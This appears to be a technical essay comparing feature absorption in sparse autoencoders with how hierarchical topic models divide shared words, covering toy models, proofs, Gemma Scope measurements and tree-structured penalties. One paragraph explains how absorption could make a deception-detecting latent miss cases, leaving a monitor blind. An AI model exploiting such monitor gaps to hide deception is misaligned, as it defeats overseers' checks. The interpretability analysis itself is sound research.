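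These results do not show how many of the differences come from equally good solutions and how many from samplers that got stuck. The comparisons are also between whole topics, so they do not show how often an individual word such as "model" moves between a parent and a child. Miller and McCoy removed the stopwords, so their results do not show whether "the" and "of" reliably return to the root.

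### A guarantee for documents

Sandler (2007) proved in *Hierarchical Mixture Models* that an algorithm can find the most specialised topic that a document belongs to on a given path. For example, a path might run from machine learning to computer science, to science, and then to a base topic for the whole collection. A document about machine learning and biology would count as partly machine learning and partly science, since science is the topic on that path closest to biology. A document about soccer would go to the base topic.

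The proof assumes an inheritance design, in which each child topic is made by randomly changing its parent's word probabilities. The changes must be large enough in total to distinguish the child, spread over many words, and independent of the changes in its siblings. Under these assumptions, the topics on a path are very likely to differ enough for an algorithm to separate their contributions to a document. The document must be long enough, but the accuracy doesn't depend on the number of topics in the rest of the tree, and the algorithm doesn't need those topics as input.

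This is a provable recovery condition, but the algorithm takes the topics on the path as input. It estimates how much a document uses each topic and does not decide which words the parent and child should contain. Suppose a sport document is 40% "the", 10% "model" and 50% "ball". The correct share for the root is half if we supply a leaf that contains only "ball", and one sixth if we supply the leaf that has absorbed shared words, and the calculation is equally valid in both cases.

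In an experiment on newsgroups, Sandler supplied a path with a base topic and a baseball topic, but no sports topic between them. Most newsgroups on unrelated subjects had weights close to zero for baseball, but hockey had weights of just under a half for both baseball and the base topic. The guarantee does not cover this case, because the path is missing a common ancestor of hockey and baseball.

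Sandler offers an algorithm for finding the topics themselves in unlabelled text, but no proof for it. On about 247,000 scientific abstracts, the algorithm put 70% in clusters where their own category was the most common. This test measured how well the algorithm grouped documents, not how it divided words between parents and children.

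## What is feature absorption, and what causes it?

Chanin and colleagues, who named feature absorption in 2024, attribute it to the SAE's sparsity penalty, which is lower when a specific latent also represents the general concept and the general latent does not activate. Later work supports much of this account but complicates it.

### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied how a language model identifies the first letter of a word, a task with an obvious right answer. Their prompts give Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, for each letter on the model's activations at the new word. Each probe's weights also provide a direction for the concept it detects.

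They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One of these SAEs has about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on a typical token. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". The latent's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) with recall (the share of S words on which it fires), is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

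The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 normally does on S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally does.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by running an ablation, setting one latent to zero and measuring the effect on the model's output. Their measure was the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. They then removed only the S component from the direction of latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect.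 The model was therefore relying on the S component inside the "short" latent to identify the letter.

### A toy model with one parent and one child

Because nobody knows a language model's true features for certain, Chanin and colleagues also generated artificial activations from four known features. The features' directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other in a 50-dimensional space. One feature is present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. The SAE has four latents and an L1 penalty.

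When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then allowed one of the rarer features to occur only together with the common one, which made it a child of the common feature. They kept its overall rate at 5%. The SAE now learned this:

| Latent | When it fires | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | The parent is present without the child | Parent |
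| Child's latent | The child is present | Parent + child |
| Each of the other two | Its own feature is present | Its own feature |

The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly correct, but its encoder has learned a negative weight for the child. A researcher who checked only the decoder would not notice the fault.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption reduces the loss in this situation. Let f₁ and f₂ be the directions of the parent and child features, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The parent's latent has encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁. The child's latent has encoder direction f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

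If only the parent is present, the activation is f₁. The parent's latent fires at 1, the child's latent stays at 0, and the output is f₁. If both are present, the activation is f₁ + f₂. The parent's latent then fires at 1 − δ and the child's at 1, so the output is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, and only the sparsity penalty distinguishes between them. If both features are present with probability p₁₁ and the parent alone with probability p₁₀, the expected total activity of the two latents is

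p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

The expected activity is lowest at δ = 1, where the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present. In the toy model, p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, so full absorption reduces the expected activity from 0.30 to 0.25.

Part of this saving comes from the length of the child's decoder direction, which grows from 1 to √2 as δ rises. A latent with a longer direction can produce the same output with less activity, and many SAEs fix all directions at length one to rule out such savings. The child's latent then has to fire at √(1 + δ²), and the expected activity becomes p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀. In the toy model, full absorption still lowers it from 0.30 to about 0.27, a smaller saving than before.

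The proof compares only solutions of this form. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a more general conclusion about an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, in which codes are not limited to those an encoder can compute. If two latents have different directions and one, such as "labrador", is active only when the other, such as "dog", is active, then some small change to the solution lowers the loss, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain such a pair.

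Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found none that broke the optimality condition. Some pairs did break it when the same SAE processed text unlike its training data, such as French Wikipedia or computer code. These results fit the theory, but they do not show that absorption has removed a hierarchy, because a pair can also satisfy the condition if the more specific latent sometimes fires strongly by itself.

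Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active, averaging two per input, on a toy model with 12 features. It learned the same pattern for the parent and child. When a single latent represents both, the SAE can use the freed place for another feature and reconstruct the input better. In the proof's setting, partial absorption frees no place under this fixed limit, because both latents remain active until δ reaches 1.

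### Partial absorption

In the first toy model, every feature always has the same strength when it is present. Chanin and colleagues also let the parent's strength vary, and the parent's latent then sometimes fired weakly instead of falling silent:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Activity of parent's latent | Activity of child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
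| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers are consistent with the child's latent adding about 0.78 units of the parent's direction whenever it fires, and the parent's latent adding the rest. When the parent's strength is below 0.78, the parent's latent would have nothing left to add, and it could not subtract the excess because its activity cannot be negative.

A weaker form of absorption also appeared when the hierarchy was imperfect. If the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone.

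### Absorption and feature splitting

Researchers had already noticed that a general latent in a small SAE can correspond to several narrower latents in a larger one, a pattern they call feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a Gemma Scope SAE, where latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each has a clear meaning, and together they represent what a single "starts with L" latent would.

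With absorption, a latent still appears to cover the whole concept, but it has exceptions that are hard to predict from its other examples. The missing cases are scattered over many latents that mainly represent particular words rather than the concept. A researcher who wanted to detect every word starting with S would have to find all of these latents.

Chanin and colleagues separate the two cases by giving a classifier more and more latents to predict the letter. For L, adding a second latent clearly improves the F1 score, because each of the two covers a different half of the concept. In a typical case without splitting, each extra latent adds less than 0.01, because a latent for a single word covers so little of the concept.

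In Dorrell's theory, feature splitting and absorption are closely related because both replace a hierarchy with categories that never occur together. Splitting "dog" might produce a latent for each breed. Absorption leaves one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs, and the second looks like a latent for all dogs.

### Measuring how often absorption happens

To estimate an absorption rate for a letter, Chanin and colleagues first find its main latents, starting with the most predictive one and adding others as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step keeps ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption. Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents. Finally, they estimate the effect of ablating each latent that is active on those words.

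A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that first letter that the probe classifies correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and expect similar results from a fairly wide range of values, such as 0.5 to 3.0 for the difference in effect.

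Chanin and colleagues think the measure probably underestimates absorption, because it does not count a word if several latents share the absorbed direction or if a main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating a latent at the original word has little effect.

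A later version drops the ablation and instead requires one other latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. This version works in any layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports this score and a "mean fractional" score, which can detect partial absorption because it measures how much other latents contribute when the main latents supply less than the full component. All of these measures need a concept that people have defined in advance and can label reliably.

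### The effects of width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per token. Very sparse SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision but low recall, while those in denser SAEs tended to have high recall but low precision. No SAE latent matched the probe's F1 score.

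*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in 36 other SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the version without ablation. It compared SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty to Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents. The highest rates, between 22% and 32%, came from Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 20 to 40 active per token. No Top-K SAE with 160 or more active latents exceeded 2.4%.

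Allowing more active latents does not necessarily solve the problem, however. The table shows results for the wide Top-K SAEs as the number of active latents rises. In it, a letter's parent latent is the one whose encoder best matches the probe for that letter, and a child latent is any other latent that activates on tokens at least half of which start with that letter. The first row also counts the few extra parent latents that some letters have.

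| | 40 active latents | 160 active latents | 640 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a letter's tokens on which a child latent fires but no parent latent does | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the parent latent fires when a child latent does | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Number of letters for which the parent latent fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| F1 score of the parent latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

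With 640 active latents, the parent latent almost always fires when a child does, but it also fires for about eight other letters. The middle setting has the highest F1 score of the three, 0.55, which is still far too low for a reliable detector. Some researchers have therefore changed the design of the SAE instead, as in Matryoshka SAEs.

An SAE can also have a low absorption rate because none of its latents properly represents the feature. The absorption rate of the ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8%, but in the sparsest of them the parent latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens. No other latent carried the letter on the tokens they missed, so those tokens did not count as absorbed.

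The Top-K results also suggest that a parent latent can fail to fire without learning the negative weight seen in the toy model. With 20 active latents, the encoder gave the parent latent a positive value on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a child latent fired. A positive value would have been enough for it to fire in a ReLU SAE, but here 20 other latents had larger values. The parent latent was usually well below the cutoff. In SAEs with 80 or more active latents, its median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900.

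### Are the absorbing latents really children?

The sparsity explanation assumes that the specific feature never occurs without the general one, as "short" never occurs without an initial S. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that many absorbing latents do not fit this assumption. In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the parent latent for S missed 682 of the S tokens in the test set. Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, and a single latent accounted for 306. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it fires on "stasis" but also on "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S.

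The researchers identified 7,067 absorbing latents across the SAEs with any absorption. In every case, the parent latent fired on less than 70% of the tokens that activate the absorbing latent. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. The 70% test is partly circular, because a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires on tokens where the parent latent does not. An absorbing latent that fires only on "short" would also fail the test, even though "short" always starts with S.

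Better evidence is that about half the tokens that activate the absorbing latents do not start with the letter in question, at least in the six Top-K SAEs with the most absorption. Many of these latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor". The proof by Chanin and colleagues does not cover such latents, and their toy model with an imperfect hierarchy had far fewer exceptions. A strict hierarchy is enough for training to favor absorption, but it may not be necessary.

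Absorption also explains only some of the tokens that a general latent misses. For each letter, Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose the most selective latent that still covered most of the letter's tokens. Only 19% of the tokens these latents missed were absorbed. Many of the rest were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". The model represents the first letter of these words only weakly, so the SAE has little to detect.

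### When the parent replaces its children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the term "parent absorption" for the reverse effect. In their theory, a general latent replaces the specific ones, so that a single "fruit" latent stands for apples, bananas and pears, and the differences between them are lost.

Each child has a direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction, rᵢ is what distinguishes the child, and α is the size of that difference. All of the directions v and rᵢ have length one and are at right angles. If k children are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions. The SAE pays a fixed charge λ for each active latent, however strongly it fires. The two ways of representing the activation then cost

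one latent per child: λk

one latent for the parent: λ + α²k.

The first has no reconstruction error, while the second loses k differences, each with a squared length of α². The parent alone is cheaper when λ + α²k < λk, which means

λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children, 0.375 for three, and close to 0.25 for many. There is no threshold for one active child, because a child latent incurs the same sparsity penalty as a parent latent and leaves no error.

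This last case is the relevant one for "short", since each token in the first-letter task is a single word. The child latents in this theory also contain the parent's direction, just as latent 1085 contains part of the S direction. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' alternative to absorption is therefore close to what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues state that their threshold does not predict whether a latent will skip some of its cases.

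In artificial data, the parent became the better option within 15% of the predicted threshold for all 30 combinations of settings. But this check scored the same two options directly, so it confirms the formula but not how a trained SAE behaves. Trained Top-K SAEs switched between the options close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences between children.

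The tests on a real model, Pythia-160m, gave mixed results. The researchers chose in advance a test based on which latent fired most strongly for each word in a family, such as the kinds of fruit. Their theory predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the threshold and how often a family's words shared a top latent, but the observed correlation was +0.41. The researchers attribute much of this discrepancy to a flaw in the measure, which depends on the size of the family.

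They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a family's parent direction and its children's directions. In a family with a lower threshold, the decoder directions should match the parent better relative to the children. The correlations, adjusted for family size, were −0.681 in layer 6 and −0.933 in layer 11. When they applied the measure to new families without changing the method, the correlations were −0.605 and −0.914. Random groupings of words did not reproduce them.

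This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond the first set of families. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because the researchers used family size in place of k, the number of children present at once. After the adjustment for family size, the threshold depends mostly on α. The correlations therefore mainly show that a family's decoder directions favour the parent more when its children differ less.

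### Does training find the best solution?

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss, but their proof leaves open whether training reaches the lowest loss. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe another way absorption can arise. They analyse SAEs whose activation function enforces sparsity, so the loss contains only the reconstruction error. Many solutions bring their approximation of this loss to zero, including some that match none of the true features.

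Tang and colleagues also show that hierarchies produce absorption patterns at partial minima. These are solutions that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder, so training may stop there even if a better solution exists. If absorption occurs because training gets stuck, better training could avoid it, but if absorption is the best solution under the SAE's objective, better training would produce more of it.

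Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested what SAEs learn when many features overlap. Earlier theory had shown that the best dictionary for a single parent and child contains one direction for the parent and one for the two combined. Plascencia trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on artificial data with 256 features in only 64 dimensions, varying the share of features that belonged to parent-child pairs. None of the 200 main runs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that combined two features closely enough to count as a merger. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method gave the same result.

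The SAEs in the main runs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true code. For a typical feature, the best-matching latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Training twice as long at the most promising setting changed almost nothing.

These SAEs also failed when the data contained no parent-child pairs, so hierarchy cannot be the reason. The experiment shows that a proof about the best solution for two features is not enough to predict what a trained SAE will learn from hundreds of them. However, the data were much more crowded than in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, which had four features in 50 dimensions, and the SAEs lacked some techniques researchers use to improve training. The experiment therefore does not show how hierarchy affects an SAE whose latents already match most features.

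## Do the two cases share a cause, or only a resemblance?

Feature absorption moves general content down into a specific latent, whereas in the trees that Blei and colleagues fitted to scientific abstracts, general content mostly moved up to the root. This difference suggests that the two cases are only superficially alike. But some topic models also copy shared words into their specific topics, so a common explanation would have to account for both directions.

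### Published comparisons

Researchers have connected SAEs with topic models, but apparently have not addressed this point. Girrbach and Akata, who derived the L1 objective from a topic model, assume that topic strengths are independent. A parent and a child violate this assumption, because the child never occurs without the parent. Girrbach and Akata leave the link between hierarchical SAEs and hierarchical topic models to future work.

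They also turn trained SAEs into ordinary topic models by learning a word distribution for each latent. A background distribution of overall word frequencies has a weight of 30%, so the latents do not have to account for common words. Raising that weight from 10% to 90% made the topics in 50-topic models more distinct, but lowered their average coherence rating from 78 to 70 out of 100. The background changes only how people read the latents. It cannot make a silent latent fire, because the SAE has already finished training.

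Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, use SAE latents as the vocabulary of a topic model. For each document, they count the tokens on which each latent fires more strongly than in 80% of its usual firings, then fit models such as LDA to these counts. Absorption would lower the count of a general latent wherever a specific one replaces it. The SAE weaknesses they discuss are poor performance on other tasks and doubts about whether language models represent all concepts as directions. They consider both less important for topic modelling.

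Plascencia names a different precedent for hierarchical features, tree-structured sparse coding, in which a penalty makes the active components follow a tree. None of these works compares absorption with the way a topic tree divides its shared vocabulary. That comparison is an inference from separate results in the two fields, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### The same freedom in both models

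In both models, the specific component can take over more or less of the general content without worsening the fit. The general component contributes less to compensate, but its contribution can't fall below zero. In a topic tree, the leaf can therefore absorb at most the smallest root share among the documents on its path. In an SAE, the limit is the smallest ratio of the parent's strength to the child's among the inputs that contain the child. If the child always has strength 1 and the parent varies between 0.6 and 1, the child's latent can absorb up to 0.6 units of the parent's direction.

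One sport document without any root words would reduce the limit for the sport leaf to zero. Similarly, one input with the child feature but not the parent rules out error-free absorption. Absorption with some error is still possible, because a small error on rare inputs can be outweighed by a lower penalty on common ones. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, partial absorption still occurred despite such exceptions.

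The parent is easier to identify. In an SAE, inputs that contain only the parent show its direction, and the parent's latent in the toy model kept exactly the right direction. A topic tree may have no documents containing only root words, but documents from two branches can still be used together to identify the root topic. How much of the parent the child also contains remains an open question.

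According to Dorrell, features can remain separate in an optimal dictionary if each occurs alone in at least one input and none is present too often. Flat topic models have a similar condition, that each topic has at least one document to itself. A child that always occurs with its parent cannot meet either condition.

### A cost on the dictionary and a cost on the code

One possible reason for the different directions is that the two kinds of model penalise different things. A prior that favours topics with few words applies to the dictionary and discourages storing "the" in many topics, whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty applies to the code and discourages activating many latents.

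Suppose a parent feature has 20 children, and each of 1,000 inputs contains the parent and one child. If each child's latent holds only what is specific to that child, every input activates two latents. If each child's latent also contains the parent, every input activates only one, but the dictionary holds 20 extra copies of the parent's direction. Copying saves 1,000 activations, or 50 per copy, so it lowers the total penalty unless the penalty for one copy is greater than the penalty for 50 activations. With 100,000 inputs, that threshold rises to 5,000 activations, because the dictionary stores each copy once but activations are penalized on every input.

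A standard SAE has no separate penalty for repeating the same content in several decoder directions. Dorrell shows that the L1 objective has the same solutions, apart from scaling, as one that penalizes both the squared lengths of the decoder directions and the latents' squared total activity. This second objective does penalize the dictionary, but the penalty depends on how long each direction is, not on how many directions share the same content. Because its solutions are the same, it does not prevent absorption either.

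An SAE with enough latents would take copying much further. If an input activates two latents with perpendicular directions at strength 1, the total activity is 2, but a single latent pointing at that input would have an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. Dorrell concludes that a sufficiently wide dictionary has an optimal solution with one latent per input. In practice the number of latents is limited, and this limit is the main reason for an SAE to reuse a general latent. That fits the finding that absorption is more common in wider SAEs.

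The explanation needs correcting for topic models. Function words gathered at the root of the *Journal of the ACM* tree even though Blei and colleagues set η below 1, the range that favours topics with few words, only at the leaves.

The prior on the code was much stronger. In the earlier example of the 100-word coatings abstract, a weight of 0.08 for each topic made copying about 18 times as probable as gathering. The tree's level prior is equivalent to a weight of 50 for the root and 50 for everything below it. With these weights, the same formula makes the root about 5 × 10¹⁸ times as likely to supply the abstract's stopwords as to supply nothing. The tree's prior therefore heavily penalizes leaving the root unused, whereas an SAE is never penalized for leaving a latent inactive.

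This prior keeps the root from going unused, but it doesn't prevent all copying of root content into the leaves. In the sport example, the leaf it favoured most still absorbed a small part of the root topic, though far less than under a uniform prior. Changing the level prior can therefore change the direction in which shared content moves, even when the tree stays the same.

Experiments by Wallach and colleagues support the emphasis on the code. Stopwords gathered together when only the prior on topic proportions was asymmetric, but not when only the prior on words was. The model with only an asymmetric word prior did so badly on newspaper articles and newsgroup postings that they left it out of their graph for those collections.

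But these experiments do not show that a penalty on the dictionary is useless. An asymmetric word prior reduces the penalty for storing common words in every topic, whereas a fair test would increase it. Fan and colleagues came closer to such a test and got good results, but they also reserved a topic for common words, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the higher penalty.

### Closer matches than hierarchical LDA

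Other topic models resemble absorption more closely than the *Journal of the ACM* tree does.

| Model | Cost of using the general component | Cost of copying its content | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical LDA with a strong level prior | Low, and avoiding it is costly | Paid once per topic | Function words gather at the root |
| LDA with a symmetric prior | Paid in each document | Paid once per topic | Every topic repeats function words |
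| Hofmann's model with shared proportions | None | None | The leaf can take over everything |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | Paid on each input | No separate charge | A specific latent absorbs the general one |

LDA with a symmetric prior comes closest to sharing absorption's cause. The model penalizes adding a second topic to a document, so a specific topic tends to include its own copy of the shared words. The result can also look like absorption. In the symmetric fit by Wallach and colleagues, one topic's top words were all function words. An analyst might mistake it for the model's only function-word topic, although other topics repeated the most common of these words. Counting only the words assigned to that topic would miss many stopwords, much as the "starts with S" latent misses "short".

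Hofmann's degenerate case more closely matches the outcome of feature absorption, because the parent becomes completely inactive. But maximum likelihood merely permits that solution, whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty favours it.

### Where the mathematics differs

The penalty for using a second topic and the penalty for using a second latent come from different formulas. Topic proportions add up to one, so an L1 penalty on them would be the same for every mixture. Girrbach and Akata derive the L1 penalty from a prior on the topics' total strength, with a uniform Dirichlet prior on their proportions. A Dirichlet prior with parameters below 1 would add another term that favours uneven mixtures.

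A uniform prior also favoured absorption in the sport example, but for a different reason. The calculation there averaged over all possible mixtures, which favours topics that fit tightly around the documents. Girrbach and Akata look for the single most probable mixture, which a uniform prior does not affect. Merging also has a different benefit in each model. A combined topic still has to produce every word in the document, whereas a combined latent can replace two latents with less total activity. Both models therefore have an incentive to use fewer components, but it takes a different form in each.

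The two cases also differ in what counts as a mistake. A topic model assumes that each word occurrence comes from one node, so if the leaf produces "gene", the parent did not produce that occurrence. But two latents can fire on the same token, and both should if both features are present. Zheng and colleagues had to deal with this difference when they used latents as words, because LDA treats the counts in a document as if the words competed for a fixed number of places. One of their models instead lets each latent fire or stay silent on every token.

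The evidence about what an SAE should have found is also better. Chanin and colleagues showed that the language model represents and uses the initial S of "short", so the "starts with S" latent is demonstrably wrong when it does not fire on that word. For real abstracts, we have no comparable evidence about whether the parent or the leaf topic "really" produced an occurrence of "gene".

Finally, an SAE can cancel a direction by adding its opposite, but a topic model has no equivalent because probabilities can't be negative. If the sport leaf has absorbed "the", no other topic can subtract that word's probability in a document that doesn't contain it. If a child latent has absorbed its parent's direction, an SAE could correct the excess with another latent that points the opposite way. A child that appears without its parent can therefore rule out the absorbed leaf in a topic model, whereas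 in an SAE it means that absorption requires another active latent. Sun and colleagues, whose results Dorrell explains, found pairs of opposite directions among SAE latents that fire on 10% to 50% of inputs. The latents in each pair represent the positive and negative values of one quantity, so the finding does not show that SAEs use cancellation to correct absorption.

### When an SAE favours the parent

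SAEs do not always move content towards the child. *HiPACE* describes the reverse effect, in which a parent latent replaces its children. This looks more like a topic tree, except that the leaves of a topic tree keep their distinctive words.

An SAE that matched a topic tree would use one latent for the parent and one for what distinguishes each child. With k children present, this takes k + 1 active latents. Child latents that each contain the parent's direction need only k, and both arrangements reconstruct the activation perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also consider a compromise that keeps the parent and only some of the differences. Whatever the penalty per active latent, either the parent alone or the full set of child latents has a loss at least as low as the compromise's. Among these options, the arrangement that resembles a topic tree therefore never has the lowest loss.

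Content can also move up when the dictionary has no latent for the child. Dorrell finds that if "dog" has a latent and "labrador" does not, an optimal dictionary has to mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. A tree with too few nodes might similarly have to keep specialised words in a general topic, but the reason would be a lack of topics rather than a sparsity penalty.

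### Which fault is easier to notice

A yeast topic without "gene" is easy to read correctly because the word appears in the genetics topic above it, and every document assigned to the yeast leaf also passes through that node. Even if the leaf has absorbed "gene", the path still shows that the document is about genetics. The genetics node's share alone would understate the amount of genetics in a document, but an analyst could correct this by adding the shares of the nodes below.

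An SAE has no such path. When the "short" latent fires, nothing in the code marks it as a special case of "starts with S". The copied content is also harder to see than in a topic model, where a repeated "the" appears near the top of each word list. Researchers often interpret a latent from its dashboard, a page of text on which it fires strongly. The dashboard for the S latent might show only words starting with S, and the one for the "short" latent only variants of "short". Neither shows that the S latent doesn't fire on "short", because dashboards leave out text where a latent should have fired but did not.

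Checking inactive topics at random would rarely find a general topic that a specific one has replaced, because most topics have nothing to do with any given document. This limits what Girrbach and Akata's test can show. They had a language model judge one active and one inactive topic for each document, and their accuracy figures imply that it judged about 95% of the inactive topics irrelevant. They had also merged latents with similar words into broader topics, which could put a general latent and the specific ones that replace it in the same topic and hide the replacement.

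False negatives matter most when a latent is used to detect every case of something, such as bias or deceptive behaviour, which are the examples Chanin and colleagues give. Suppose a latent for deception fires on most of the lies a researcher tests, but a narrower latent for false financial statements has absorbed the deception direction. A monitor based only on the general latent would miss those statements, even though every example on that latent's dashboard looks right. Chanin and colleagues add that absorption makes it harder to explain a model's behaviour in terms of a few latents, because the latent that appears to represent a concept may be inactive when the model uses that concept.

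## Do the topic modellers' remedies carry over to sparse autoencoders?

Absorption arises at least partly because an SAE's loss penalizes every active latent. Changing the penalty should therefore change where general content ends up, as changing the level prior did in topic models. The simplest change is to exempt a general component from the penalty.

### A component that is always on

The background topic held common words, and every document could use it. An SAE already has a similar component, the offset c in x̂ = Dz + c, usually called the decoder bias. The SAE adds c to every reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty does not apply to it.

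A background topic's share can differ between documents, but the bias contributes the same amount to every input. Suppose a feature has no latent of its own and is present at strength 1 in a share p of the inputs. If the bias contains t units of the feature's direction, the average squared error along that direction is

p(1 − t)² + (1 − p)t²,

which is lowest at t = p. A feature present in every input can therefore sit in the bias at full strength, with no error. But if 8% of tokens start with S (an invented figure), the bias holds only 0.08 units of "starts with S", and the error on an S token falls from 1 to just 0.85.

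Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed this in a toy SAE with one latent and two independent features. The latent learned one feature correctly. The bias picked up the other with a magnitude of 0.2; that feature was present in 20% of the inputs. They describe the bias as tracking an always-on feature, which makes it a parent of every other feature.

The bias could hold "starts with S" at full strength only if some latent subtracted it from every token that doesn't start with S. That latent would have to be active on 92% of tokens, whereas an ordinary S latent is active on 8%. A mid-level parent needs something between a bias and an ordinary latent, a component that stays off when the parent is absent and adds little or nothing to the sparsity penalty when one of the parent's children is active.

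### A penalty that follows the tree

In their 2024 paper on absorption, Chanin and colleagues named hierarchical sparse coding as a promising direction for future work. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) used this method in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* to reconstruct images and documents from a dictionary whose components form a tree. A component can be active only if all its ancestors are active.

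To encourage this, the method forms a group for each node, consisting of the node and all its descendants, and charges for each group instead of each component:

Ω(z) = Σ_g w_g ‖z_g‖.

Here z_g contains the activations in group g, and w_g is the group's weight. The size ‖z_g‖ can be the largest activation in the group (the maximum norm) or the square root of the sum of the squared activations (the L2 norm). A leaf's activation counts in its own group and again in the group of every node above it, so leaving the parent inactive lowers the penalty much less than it would under L1.

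Suppose an input contains a parent and a child feature, both at strength 1 and at right angles, and every decoder direction has length one. Two separate latents then incur an L1 penalty of 2. If the child's latent has fully absorbed the parent, it fires alone and the penalty is √2, or about 1.41.

The tree penalty has two groups, {parent, child} and {child}. With the maximum norm and equal weights, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the separate latents and 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 for the absorbed one, so the incentive is now to keep the latents separate. The table also includes a partly absorbed case, in which the child's latent contains 0.3 units of the parent for each unit of the child.

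| Penalty | Separate latents | Partly absorbed | Fully absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.00 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Number of active groups | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tree penalty, maximum norm | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.83 |
| Tree penalty, L2 norm | 2.41 | 2.30 | 2.83 |

Jenatton and colleagues start with a penalty that counts the groups with any activity, then turn to smoother norms. The count removes the incentive for absorption but does not create one against it. The L2 norm rules out full absorption but still slightly favours partial absorption.

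The maximum norm also favours partial absorption if the parent is stronger than the child. With a parent at strength 3 and a child at strength 1, the norm is lowest when both latents fire at 1.67. The parent's latent would then still fire, but below the parent's actual strength.

### The tree penalty on text

Jenatton and colleagues tested the method on 1,714 NIPS papers from 1988 to 1999. They removed words that appeared fewer than ten times, leaving 8,274, and described each paper by its word frequencies. They used a fixed tree of 13 topics and the maximum norm, and required the topics and the code to be non-negative. Stopwords ended up at the root, as in the trees of Blei and colleagues. The topics below it reflected subfields such as neuroscience, optimisation and learning theory.

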